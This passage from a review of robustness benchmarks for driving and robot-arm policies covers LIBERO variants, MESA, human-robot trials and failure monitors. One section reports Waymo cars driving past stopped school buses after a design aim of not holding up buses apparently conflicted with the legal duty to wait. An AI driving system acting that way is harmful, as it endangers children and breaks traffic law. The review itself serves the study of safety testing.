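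| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 16.77 m | 1.99 m | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive | 1.97 m | 2.39 m | 52.7% | 28.2% |

UniAD came much closer to the safe paths but crashed almost as often as before, while SparseDrive moved further from them and its collisions nearly halved. The 28.2% figure is probably a little optimistic, because Theocharous and colleagues chose the version of SparseDrive that did best in closed-loop tests. The training also made SparseDrive worse on ordinary recorded drives, where its distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.95 to 1.62 m.

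In NeuroNCAP, SparseDrive already detected the threatening car in 93.5% of observations within 35 m before this training. It still crashed in more than half of the runs, so missed detections can't explain most of the collisions.

Reconstructed scenes can contain holes or misshapen vehicles in views that the original cameras barely covered, and Theocharous and colleagues had to remove some bad scenes by eye. The threats in their scenes are all vehicles, so the scenes do not test whether a planner avoids a child who runs into the road.

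### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

School buses are among the most familiar vehicles in the United States, but a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for one on September 22, 2025, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing control arm extended. All 50 states require vehicles to stop for a bus showing these signals, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

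The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on October 17. Its opening file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), estimated that 2,000 vehicles had the system under investigation. Waymo later recalled 3,067 vehicles.

NHTSA's recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its arm was still out. According to the notice, Waymo had designed its system to avoid holding up buses, including school buses. One possible explanation is that this aim conflicted with the duty to wait.

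Waymo installed new software between November 5 and 17. School officials in Austin, Texas, reported at least three more incidents after that, according to The Washington Times (2025). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later began examining another incident in Austin, on January 12, 2026. It had not determined a probable cause when it described the investigation.

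Several factors came together in these cases, and the benchmarks include most of them in some form:

| Factor | Closest test | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A familiar vehicle that requires a different response | Theocharous and colleagues | The vehicle is on a collision course and gives no signal |
| A signal that forbids driving on | Red lights in the scenarios of Yu and colleagues | The signal is a fixed traffic light |
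| Waiting until the danger has passed | Blocked roads in Fail2Drive | The wait ends when the obstacle disappears |
| People who may be hidden by the bus | Hidden road users in the scenarios of Yu and colleagues | They can't react to the car |
| Other traffic | Distelzweig and colleagues | No traffic lights or stop signs |

Unfamiliar weather and strange objects are not on the list because nothing in the recall notice points to them. School buses are common in both cities, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar pixels would probably not have raised an alarm.

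WOD-E2E's rare situations could include a stopped school bus, but its segments average about 11 seconds and the tested planner doesn't control the car. A planner could score well by planning to stop, even if it would soon have driven off again. A closer match would be a closed-loop paired test with the same bus in the same street, its stop arm out in one run and folded in the other. The car should wait for as long as the arm is out and pass when it is folded.

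## What do the more realistic robot benchmarks change?

The surroundings of a tabletop robot arm can differ from its training data in many ways, even without fog or oncoming traffic. The table lists nine factors that testers vary, with invented examples. The last column applies the idea behind simple changes. It shows whether the arm would still succeed if it repeated the movement that worked before.

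| Factor | Example | Would the old movement still work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object appearance | A white bowl becomes red | Yes |
| Object geometry | The mug has no handle | Often not |
| Placement | The bowl stands 15 cm further left | No |
| Camera | Someone knocks the camera by 5° | Yes |
| Background | A black cloth covers the table | Yes |
| Lighting | The lamp moves to the other side | Yes |
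| Starting pose | The arm starts with its elbow bent | Not until the arm corrects its pose |
| Instruction | "Pick up" becomes "lift", or "soup" becomes "sauce" | Yes for the first, no for the second |
| People nearby | A helper wears a new coat, or reaches across the table | Yes for the first, no for the second |

Changing the camera leaves the old movement correct, but in practice it is one of the hardest factors, so changes of this kind are not always mild.

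Testers have varied such factors in simulators for several years. Factor World (2023) changed them one at a time and in pairs. THE COLOSSEUM (2024) has 20 tasks and can also combine changes. A comparison in *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists THE COLOSSEUM as varying the layout, background, lighting and camera, but not the starting pose or the instruction. Newer benchmarks add these two factors, and some studies use real robots or put people next to the robot. All of them measure how well the robot acts rather than how well a detector warns of unfamiliar conditions.

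### LIBERO and memorised movements

LIBERO is a collection of simulated tabletop tasks from 2023, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Many developers of VLA models report scores on it. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *MESA* that recent models succeed in more than 98% of runs.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, explain why such scores are weak evidence. They describe a task as

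$$\mathcal{T} = (l, e, G), \qquad e = (\mathcal{W}, \mathcal{O}, R_0),$$

where $l$ is the instruction and $G$ is the rule that decides whether the robot has succeeded. The environment $e$ consists of the visual surroundings $\mathcal{W}$, the objects $\mathcal{O}$ and their starting arrangement $R_0$. In the usual LIBERO test, everything except $R_0$ is the same as in training, and $R_0$ differs so little that a person can't see it. A model that has memorised the demonstrated movements can therefore get a nearly perfect score.

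Some models seem to have memorised their training tasks. When Zhou and colleagues put alphabet soup where the salad dressing usually stood, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on air. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx".

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO both keep LIBERO's tasks and training demonstrations but change the test scenes.

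### Seven factors in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues move the outside camera up to twice as far from the scene, shift it around the scene, or turn it by 2° to 10°. They change the arm's starting joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, probably in radians, which would make the largest change about 29°. They also vary the colour, direction, highlights and shadows of the lighting, give the walls, table and floor new textures, and add sensor noise such as blur and colour distortion. To change the layout, a program either adds objects from a pool of 416 or moves and turns the target. A language model rewrites the instructions in longer or more roundabout wording.

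They tested ten models, four of them versions of OpenVLA. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Test | Mean of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90.6 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Background | 67.5 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Instruction | 65.3 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 61.0 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Layout | 60.9 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |
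| Sensor noise | 50.8 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Starting pose | 30.5 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Camera | 28.5 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |

On average, changing the camera or the starting pose hurts performance far more than any other change. Doubling a camera's distance is a large change, though Fei and colleagues call their changes modest. As with the moved cups and jars in ManiGuard, the ranking depends on how much the testers changed each factor.

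The camera result also depends on a second camera. OpenVLA-OFT has one camera outside the scene and one on the arm's wrist, and Fei and colleagues move only the outside one. The version without a wrist camera did much worse. When they replaced the outside view with black frames in another test, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs. A robot whose wrist camera also shifted could do worse than the table suggests.

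In LIBERO-Plus, extra objects on the table barely affected five of the ten models, including π0, but moving the object that the robot must handle caused a large drop in performance. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target object usually stands instead of recognising it. LIBERO-Plus never recolours or reshapes the target, so it can't show whether those changes would be milder than moving it.

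They also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations from varied scenes. Its success rate over all seven factors rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a changed camera it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. One reason may be that the correct movement stays the same when only the camera changes, so the model just has to learn to interpret a new view. From a new starting pose, it also has to move differently.

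### When a model ignores the instruction

Rewording the instruction was one of the milder changes, and it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 15.6 points. This could mean that the model can follow different wordings, or that it doesn't use the instruction much. Fei and colleagues tested this by leaving the instruction blank. The success rate hardly changed in the suite where the robot picks out different objects, but it fell significantly in the suite of longer tasks.

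The next test changed the meaning of the instruction. In a scene with both alphabet soup and tomato sauce, the robot had learned to fetch the soup, but the new instruction was to fetch the sauce. The success rate dropped to almost zero, and the arm often fetched the soup anyway.

Rewording an instruction is therefore like making a simple obstacle change, and a model can pass the test without using the instruction. To test whether the model uses it, a benchmark has to change the instruction so that it requires a different action.

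### Two changes at once

LIBERO-Plus also includes a test of whether the losses from separate changes multiply when the changes occur together. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Fei and colleagues measure the interaction as a covariance among the successful runs, which simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}.$$

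The result is negative exactly when

$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}} < \frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}} \cdot \frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

In an invented example, a robot succeeds in 95% of runs in the original setup, 76% with a new camera angle and 57% with new lighting. It keeps 80% of its original success rate with the new angle and 60% with the new lighting. If these fractions multiplied, it would keep 48% under both changes and succeed in 45.6% of runs. A negative $\Delta$ means that the robot succeeds less often than this when both changes are made.

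Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each of six changes and each pair of them. They report that success under a pair was consistently lower than the product of the success rates under each change alone. The earlier estimate of 14 successes in 80 under three changes at once, based on the real-arm trials by Xu and colleagues, also came from multiplying success rates. That estimate would be too high if π0 on a real arm behaves like OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, but results from one model in simulation are weak evidence that it does.

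### Moved objects in LIBERO-PRO

Unlike LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-PRO changes the objects themselves, varying their colour, texture and size. Separate tests move the objects, reword the instruction, change the task or alter the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which all succeed in more than 90% of runs on the original LIBERO.

Moving the objects or slightly changing the task cut the models' success rates to nearly zero. The headline result is a fall to 0.0%, with at least one exception. When objects were moved in one of the four suites, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of runs, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. Performance appeared more stable when the objects looked different or the instruction was reworded, though this varied between models and suites. Zhou and colleagues attribute this apparent stability to overfitting. A benchmark that only recoloured and resized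 objects would clearly have understated the problem here.

Success also depends on how far the object is moved. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when an object was moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4. The simulator's unit is probably a metre, so these distances would be 20 and 40 cm.

Results for the same factor can differ widely between LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO. π0 had a 70.4% success rate under LIBERO-Plus's layout changes, but scored zero with moved objects in the LIBERO-PRO suite where π0.5 got 38%. The LIBERO-Plus layout score includes scenes where the target stays in place and only the clutter changes, and objects may also be moved shorter distances.

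Wilcox and colleagues object that the harder versions of LIBERO keep its narrow training data and produce near-zero scores for all current models, which makes the models hard to rank. This criticism is fair for LIBERO-PRO's position test but not for LIBERO-Plus, where several models already scored above 60% in 2025.

### Newer scores on LIBERO-Plus

Models have improved on LIBERO-Plus since then, but not on every factor. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes MCF-Proto, which expresses its movements relative to what it observes rather than in fixed room coordinates. *RoboSeed* (2026) tests a model called ABot-M0. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model, which both chooses actions and predicts how the scene will change. The table gives their success rates in per cent. A dash means that the paper's main results give no figure.

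| Factor | OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 | MCF-Proto, May 2026 | ABot-M0, October 2026 | ΔWAM, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | 56.4 | 69.7 | 65.7 | 60.9 |
| Starting pose | 31.9 | 66.0 | 60.8 | 96.2 |
| Layout | 74.2 | 82.1 | – | 58.4 |
| Sensor noise | 75.8 | 84.0 | – | – |
| Instruction | 79.5 | 80.1 | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 98.3 | 94.9 | 86.8 |
| Background | 93.3 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

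The starting pose was OpenVLA-OFT's worst factor but is ΔWAM's best, while ΔWAM does worse than OpenVLA-OFT on layout. The order of difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as the test. The camera is still a problem for all three newer models.

ABot-M0 succeeds in 96.75% of runs on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without further training. *RoboSeed* warns that some factors are changed more strongly than others, so a lower score on one factor doesn't establish what caused the failures.

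*ΔWAM* reports an overall score of 87.8%, but this can't safely be compared with the 80.03% because the paper may have used a different mix of test variants. *DIVA* (2026) lists the 10,030 variants, from 1,076 with a new background to 1,601 with sensor noise, and each normally counts once. With these counts, the model's scores in the table would give an overall score of at most 83.4%, even if it never failed under noise.

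### Recolouring a cube or the floor

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, show how much it matters which part of a scene changes colour. They tested world models, neural networks that predict what will happen if the robot takes a given action. A planner tries 300 action sequences in the model, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, generates new ones similar to those, and repeats this 30 times.

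In the cube task, a simulated arm must bring a cube to within 4 cm of a target. The arm's final position doesn't matter, so a policy that moves at random succeeds 48% of the time, and a score of 50% shows almost no skill.

The three models represent the image differently. LeWM compresses the whole image into a single vector and learns from the task's data alone. DINO-WM keeps separate features for each patch of the image, taken from a network pre-trained on other images. SlotContrast-WM groups similar pre-trained features into "slots", ideally one for each object.

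Nazirjonov and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Original | Test values | Effect on LeWM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cube colour | Crimson | Red, blue, yellow | Fairly mild |
| Arm colour | Purple | Red, black | Fairly mild |
| Cube size | 0.020 m | 0.012 m, 0.028 m | Fairly mild |
| Background (floor) colour | Slate | Brown, magenta | Close to random |
| Camera angle | 0° | 5° sideways, up or down | Close to random |

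DINO-WM and SlotContrast-WM stayed close to their original scores under all of these changes.

Recolouring the floor and recolouring the cube in the same scene thus had very different effects on LeWM, and a benchmark that averaged them into one "colour" score would hide that difference. The floor probably fills much more of the image than the cube, so its colour has more influence on a vector that summarises the whole image. The trials by Xu and colleagues fit this explanation, since the black table hurt π0 more than recolouring the objects did.

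But the effect of changing object colour isn't always mild, even for the same model. In a second task, PushT, the robot pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface. LeWM's success collapsed in this task when the objects changed colour. All three models also struggled with a new background colour. They failed with differently shaped objects too, because shape affects how an object moves when pushed.

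Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that pre-trained features explain much of the other two models' robustness. But LeWM also differs from those models in representing the scene as one vector, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Testing a model that has pre-trained features and represents the scene as one vector would help separate them.

### New positions and new objects in MESA

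MESA comes with its own training data instead of using LIBERO's. Its single-arm version has 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks, and every scene has a different set of objects. Several objects could be the target, so the robot can't work out its task without the instruction. Wilcox and colleagues then test five conditions, with 50 runs per task. These are success rates in per cent for three of their models:

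| What is new in the test | GR00T N1.6 | π0 | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the surrounding objects and their positions | 25.0 | 43.1 | 62.8 |
| The target is on the other half of the table | 23.2 | 42.2 | 68.6 |
| The target is a new example of a known kind | 22.7 | 34.0 | 55.4 |
| The task combines known steps in a new way | 15.0 | 27.5 | 46.7 |
| The target is an unknown kind of object | 14.1 | 11.6 | 26.4 |

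π0.5 seems to do better when the target is on the unfamiliar half of the table, but the two conditions have different tasks. In a comparison of matching tasks, the models generally did worse with new positions and new examples of known objects. New positions hurt π0 and GR00T N1.6 badly, while π0.5 was fairly robust.

π0.5 does much better in MESA than in LIBERO-PRO. A likely reason is that the demonstrations it learned from in MESA place objects in many different positions, while LIBERO's barely vary them. So a model's failure after an object is moved may reflect its training data as much as the model itself.

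Unknown kinds of object caused the largest drop. To find out whether the robot failed to recognise the target or failed to handle it, Wilcox and colleagues count how often it completes a task with the wrong objects. If $S$ is the share of runs with the right task and $D$ the share with a wrong one, their language following rate is

$$L = \frac{S}{S + D}.$$

For π0.5, $L$ falls from 87.6% on familiar tasks to 44.1% with unknown kinds of object. Since $S$ is 26.4% with unknown objects, $D$ must be about 33%. The arm therefore completed the wrong task more often than the right one, so difficulty handling the objects can't be the whole problem.

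A general language model did better than π0.5 with unknown kinds of object. Wilcox and colleagues let GPT-6.1-Sol control two simulated arms through software tools, without training it on their demonstrations. It succeeded in 41.2% of runs on the familiar tasks and 52.4% of runs with unknown kinds of object, while π0.5 fell from 68.7% to 18.6%. The rise for GPT-6.1-Sol may only reflect a different mix of tasks, because it was much better at moving objects than at passing them from one arm to the other. GPT-6.1-Sol was also run only 10 times on each task.

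Training on more varied tasks did not improve π0.5's success with unknown kinds of object. When Wilcox and colleagues added demonstrations of 736 other tasks, its success rate went from 26.4% to 23.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extra demonstrations in LIBERO-Plus, by contrast, contained the kinds of change used in the test.

### New clothes and new bodies

People are harder to simulate because they move and react. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) includes 164 hours of recordings of a real two-armed robot working with a person. In some tasks the two handle objects together, in others they work side by side, and in the rest the person points to what the robot should do. A run counts as successful only if the robot completes its work, follows the person's cues and never hits the person or anything they are holding.

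Song and colleagues then changed the person's appearance in two ways. For the clothing test, the original person wore clothes in two colours that were not in the training data. For the body test, two new people replaced the original person. The three people were 162 cm and 57 kg, 180 cm and 77 kg, and 170 cm and 120 kg.

| Condition | π0.5, success rate | Successes out of 120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
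| Familiar person and clothing colour | 75.8% | 91 |
| New clothing colours | 65.0% | 78 |
| New body shapes | 64.2% | 77 |

The results for the two changes differ by a single run, so the average gives no reason to think that a new body is harder than a new shirt. The drop of about 11 points from the familiar condition is also somewhat uncertain, because it is less than twice its standard error of roughly 6 points.

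Under both changes, most of the additional failures came from handling objects, and the robot continued to give way to people. But it more often failed to follow a pointing gesture from people with new body shapes. These people may also have pointed or moved differently, so body shape isn't necessarily the cause. A better test would also have the original person wear padding.

The training data may explain why the effects weren't larger. Song and colleagues varied clothing colours and used several people, so the model had already learned from both kinds of variation.

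They also made a structural change by having two people take turns beside the robot as it sorted waste. The success rate stayed at 65%, and the robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 encounters. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time, which never occurred in the training data. The sample of 20 runs is small, but the collisions are a reason to test simultaneous movement next.

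### Thin obstacles and a walking robot

In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models*, Compton, Olkin and colleagues (2026) trained a navigation policy in simulation to avoid obstacles, then ran it on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with lidar and a downward-facing depth camera. They tested it on the same ten pairs of start and goal positions with each of three kinds of obstacle, and ran every trial with and without a safety filter that adjusts the robot's speed and direction.

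| Obstacles | Reached the goal, without filter | Trials with a collision, without filter | Trials with a collision, with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solid, simple shapes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Thin cardboard tubes hanging at head height | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The robot reached its goal every time, so the success rate alone would have hidden all six collisions.

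Thinness matters because few of the lidar's beams hit a narrow object. The policy also receives a simplified version of the measurements, an image in which each pixel covers an angle of 1°. At distance $d$, such a pixel covers a width of

$$w = 2d\tan(0.5^\circ) \approx 0.0175\,d.$$

At 3 m, each column of pixels covers a width of about 5 cm, so a box 60 cm wide would fill about 11 columns, while a tube 5 cm wide would fill about one. At 6 m, the tube would cover only half a column, and the pixel might record the distance to the wall behind the tube.

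The sensor probably did detect the hanging tubes, though. The filter, which uses no learned model of obstacles, prevented every collision using a map with 5 cm cells built from measured points, presumably from the same lidar. More likely, the policy received too little detail about the tubes or hadn't learned to respond to it. Its training included railings and other thin objects, so thinness alone wasn't new.

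The filter slowed the robot, raising its average time to the goal with the ladders from 7.5 to 11.0 seconds. It also can't help with obstacles the sensor misses, so in another trial Compton and colleagues covered a glass door and window with cardboard because the robot might have tried to walk through them.

With only ten trials per condition, a robot with a true collision rate of 25% for solid obstacles would still have about a 6% chance of hitting none of them. The increase from 0 to 4 collisions is more suggestive. If the solid obstacles and the hanging tubes were equally dangerous, all four collisions would fall among the tube trials only about 4% of the time. For the two ladder collisions, the same calculation gives 24%. Compton and colleagues chose the hanging tubes to be difficult, so the 40% collision rate with them isn't an estimate of how often the robot would hit things in an ordinary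 building.

Tests with solid, simple obstacles would have made performance look better than it was, as with the warehouse robot that needed more room between pushcarts and pallets than between plain slabs. Recolouring those obstacles would not have revealed the weakness, because the lidar image contains distances and positions but no colour.

### Simulated tests and RoboArena

None of these studies combines the precision of a simulator with the variety of real use. RoboArena is an attempt to capture that variety. Wilcox and colleagues describe it as a crowdsourced platform where people compare two robot policies without knowing which is which. These preferences determine an Elo score, a type of rating best known from chess.

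The table compares the approaches. Its entries are rough judgements.

| | Simulated benchmarks | Laboratory trials | RoboArena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | High: the tester can change one factor and fix the rest | Medium: people and objects never behave exactly the same twice | Low: many factors can differ between evaluations |
| Breadth | Thousands of scenes, but only with the simulator's objects and physics | A few tasks in one or two places | Potentially wide, depending on who takes part |
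| Repeatability | High: another team can run the same starting scenes | Medium: another team can follow the protocol but needs the same equipment | Low for a single trial, better for a ranking based on many |

The simulators' clearest advantage is scale. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants, while Song and colleagues ran 120 trials per condition and Compton and colleagues ran 10. Simulated scores can still come from fairly few runs per task. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes a LIBERO-PRO protocol with 200 runs per score, 20 for each of ten tasks. If the runs were independent, a score of 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

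RoboArena can show which policy people prefer, but an Elo score doesn't reveal whether a policy failed because of the lighting, the camera or an unfamiliar object. Wilcox and colleagues compare its scores with their own success rates:

| Model | RoboArena, Elo | MESA, one arm | MESA, two arms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 1594 | 52.0% | 48.7% |
| π0-FAST | 1564 | 35.3% | 39.4% |
| PG-FM (π0 without robot pre-training) | 1527 | 22.8% | 30.4% |
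| π0 | 1449 | 31.7% | 29.6% |
| PG-Bin | 771 | – | 18.3% |

The models rank in the same order on RoboArena and in the two-armed simulation, and only π0 and PG-FM swap places in the single-arm version. On the usual Elo scale, π0.5's 145-point lead over π0 means that people would prefer π0.5 in about 70% of comparisons.

This agreement is encouraging, but five models are too few to establish that the simulation predicts real performance. The policies in RoboArena had also learned from real demonstrations, while Wilcox and colleagues trained the same designs on simulated ones. When they tested the policies trained on real demonstrations directly in MESA, the success rates were too low to rank the policies reliably.

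## Does an alarm predict that the robot will fail?

A robot's input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the robot can succeed or fail. That gives four cases for a detector that responds only to unfamiliarity:

| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar input | A car drives along an ordinary street, and the detector correctly stays silent | A car drives past a stopped school bus, and the detector gives no warning |
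| Unfamiliar input | An arm picks up a cup in a new colour, and the detector raises an unnecessary alarm | A car heads for a new kind of obstacle, and the alarm helps if it comes in time |

An OOD detector distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar input (the rows of this table), but a safety engineer wants to know whether the robot will fail (the columns). These tasks are equivalent only if the robot usually fails on unfamiliar input and rarely fails on familiar input.

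In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart in simulation, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. A run was safe if the pole stayed within 12° of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. For many settings, the resulting movements were very unlikely under the training distribution, yet the controller kept the pole up. A detector based on likelihood would have raised alarms in many of these harmless cases. Changing the mass did little harm on average, while stronger gravity and certain pole lengths did more.

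A detector can recognise novelty perfectly and still be useless for safety. In a hypothetical example, a robot makes 1,000 runs, and the detector flags exactly the 200 that take place under unfamiliar conditions. The robot fails in 5% of runs under both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so an alarm doesn't help predict failure.

| | Failures | Successes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 10 | 190 | 200 |
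| No alarm | 40 | 760 | 800 |

This detector would get a perfect score on a novelty benchmark. But it misses 40 of the 50 failures, and a run with an alarm is no more likely to fail than a run without one. Flagging 200 runs at random would catch as many failures on average. In practice, unfamiliar conditions often raise the failure rate, as they did for all seven learned models in Fail2Drive, so an alarm may well help predict failure. To find out how much it helps, a tester has to compare the failure rates with and without an alarm.

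### Judging a new setting by the robot's results

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, avoid this mismatch by looking at how well the robot performs instead of at its input. Each trial gets a cost between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one. Let $C_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi)$ be the average cost of a control policy $\pi$ over the training distribution, and $C_{\mathcal{D}'}(\pi)$ its average cost in the new setting. They count the new setting as OOD only if

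$$C_{\mathcal{D}'}(\pi) > C_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi).$$

This is narrower than the usual definition. A room that looks strange but is no harder for the robot doesn't count.

The method starts by training a policy with a guaranteed bound on its cost. It uses PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a learned system can do on new examples from the training distribution than on the examples it learned from. The engineers choose a probability distribution $P_0$ over possible policies before they see the data. Training on $m$ environments turns it into a better distribution $P$, from which they draw one policy and keep it. If that policy's average cost on the training environments is $C_S(\pi)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its average cost over the whole training distribution is no higher than

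$$\overline{C} = C_S(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{D_2(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\dfrac{2\sqrt{m}}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}}.$$

The term $D_2$ measures how far training has moved the distribution away from $P_0$. More training environments tighten the bound, and a larger $D_2$ loosens it.

The robot then makes $n$ trials in the new setting, with an average cost of $C_{S'}(\pi)$. Let $\tau$ be the amount by which this exceeds the bound, or 0 if it doesn't. If the new setting were no worse than the training distribution, the probability $p$ of seeing an average cost at least this high would satisfy

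$$p \le e^{-2n\tau^2},$$

again with probability at least $1-\delta$. When the right-hand side falls to 0.05 or less, the method declares a shift. A mirror-image test can declare that the robot does no worse than before, and if neither test is conclusive, the answer is "unknown". In a second version based on confidence intervals, the engineers can choose limits for both kinds of wrong declaration in advance.

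For the grasping experiment, Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm on 500 simulated mugs. They report a bound of 0.1 with $\delta = 0.01$. The square root in the formula above is at least 0.14 for these values, so they probably used a tighter version. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the method detected a shift after four grasps in simulation and three on a real arm. They also scattered the mugs over increasingly wide areas. The method detected a shift for ranges of 0.4 and 0.5 m in simulation, but only for 0.5 m in the real tests, which used ten mugs per range.

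Bowls were an easy case because the arm failed so often. With a bound of 0.1, the formula gives the number of trials needed for milder problems, assuming that the observed share of failures equals the true one:

| Failure rate in the new setting | Trials needed |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 30% | 38 |
| 20% | 150 |

So the robot could fail twice as often as the bound allows, and the method would still need about 150 trials to declare it.

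The other experiment used a drone that chooses its path through a field of obstacles from a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance. The drone receives a penalty that rises as it gets closer to an obstacle. In one simulated setting with four randomly placed obstacles, it did about as well as in training, with an average penalty 0.02 lower. A detector based on the maximum softmax probability still flagged 100% of the test sets, and one based on the max logit flagged 98.6%, while the task-driven method flagged 0.1%. The two older detectors did better when the new setting was only slightly harder than training, because they flagged more of those test sets.

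On a real drone, the method declared a shift when a fan blew at about 5 m/s. The wind doesn't appear in the depth image, so no detector that uses only that image, or what the policy computes from it, could have flagged it. But ten trials with narrower gaps between the obstacles weren't enough for the method to declare a shift, because the limit on $p$ fell only to 0.19.

The main drawback is that the robot has to run the trials, and possibly fail, before the method can detect a problem. Dropping a few bowls is acceptable, but a carmaker can't let a car pass ten stopped school buses to find out whether it does so safely. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead of measured ones. They also note that their method works on a batch of trials, while a robot in use meets new situations one after another. If an engineer recalculates $p$ after every trial and stops at the first value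 below 0.05, the chance of a false declaration can rise above 5%.

### Four monitors aimed at failure

Sinha and colleagues ask, as an open research question, whether a monitor can use all of a robot's sensor data to predict poor performance before a failure occurs. Four systems published in 2025 try to give such warnings in different ways.

The monitor by Lin and colleagues predicts where a vehicle will be over the next five steps and raises an alarm if the predicted path comes too close to an obstacle. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) retrains a navigation policy so that its internal features stay close to a standard Gaussian distribution on training images. A large deviation triggers an alarm, and a heat map shows which part of the image caused it, so the robot can turn away from that part or back up.

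The other two monitors are for robot arms. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns what successful runs look like and treats deviations as signs of failure. *SAFE* (2025) argues against this approach because a new task will look different from the training data even when the robot can do it. Its detector therefore learns from both successful and failed runs, using the internal features of a VLA model.

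| Monitor | Unfamiliar conditions | What counts as failure | When warnings come | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | Missing or noisy lidar readings; up to five other cars instead of one | Coming within 0.3 m of a wall or 5.4 m of another car | 4.75 to 4.93 steps ahead on average, out of 5 | 21% to 41% of alarms in the hardest settings |
| InFeR | Black images, blocked paths, people suddenly close by, unreachable goals | One of these events | Once the event has begun | "Relatively few" for the better version |
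| FAIL-Detect | A crumpled towel beside a spatula; a green towel instead of white or grey; a person pulling the towel away | The task isn't completed | During the run | Threshold limits them for successful runs |
| SAFE | Tasks that the detector was not trained on | The task isn't completed | During the run | Threshold limits them for successful runs |

The monitor by Lin and colleagues has the most detailed results, but they came after its path predictor had been trained further on data from the new conditions. With five of the 21 lidar rays missing, it caught 94% of the dangerous approaches, and 76% of its alarms were correct. Before the extra training it caught only 56%, with 92% of alarms correct. The first car to lose five rays would have no such data to train on, so its warning system would be much weaker. The extra training mattered less with five other cars on the track, where the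 monitor caught 97% of dangerous approaches without it and 98% with it. Only 54% and 59% of its alarms were correct, respectively. The monitor also receives the exact positions of the vehicle and all obstacles, which a real car would have to estimate from the same faulty sensors.

Wang and colleagues recorded 180 test trajectories of ten seconds each. In half of them, a sensor failure, a blocked path or a person close by was present from the eight-second mark, and an alarm in any frame from then on counted as a detection. Half of the 180 trajectories came from new kinds of office and garden, so the test could penalise a detector that flags any unfamiliar place. But the "failures" are events that the researchers expected to be dangerous. A closed door counts as one whether or not the original policy would have driven into it, so the test measures how well a detector recognises expected dangers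 rather than how well it predicts the policy's actual failures.

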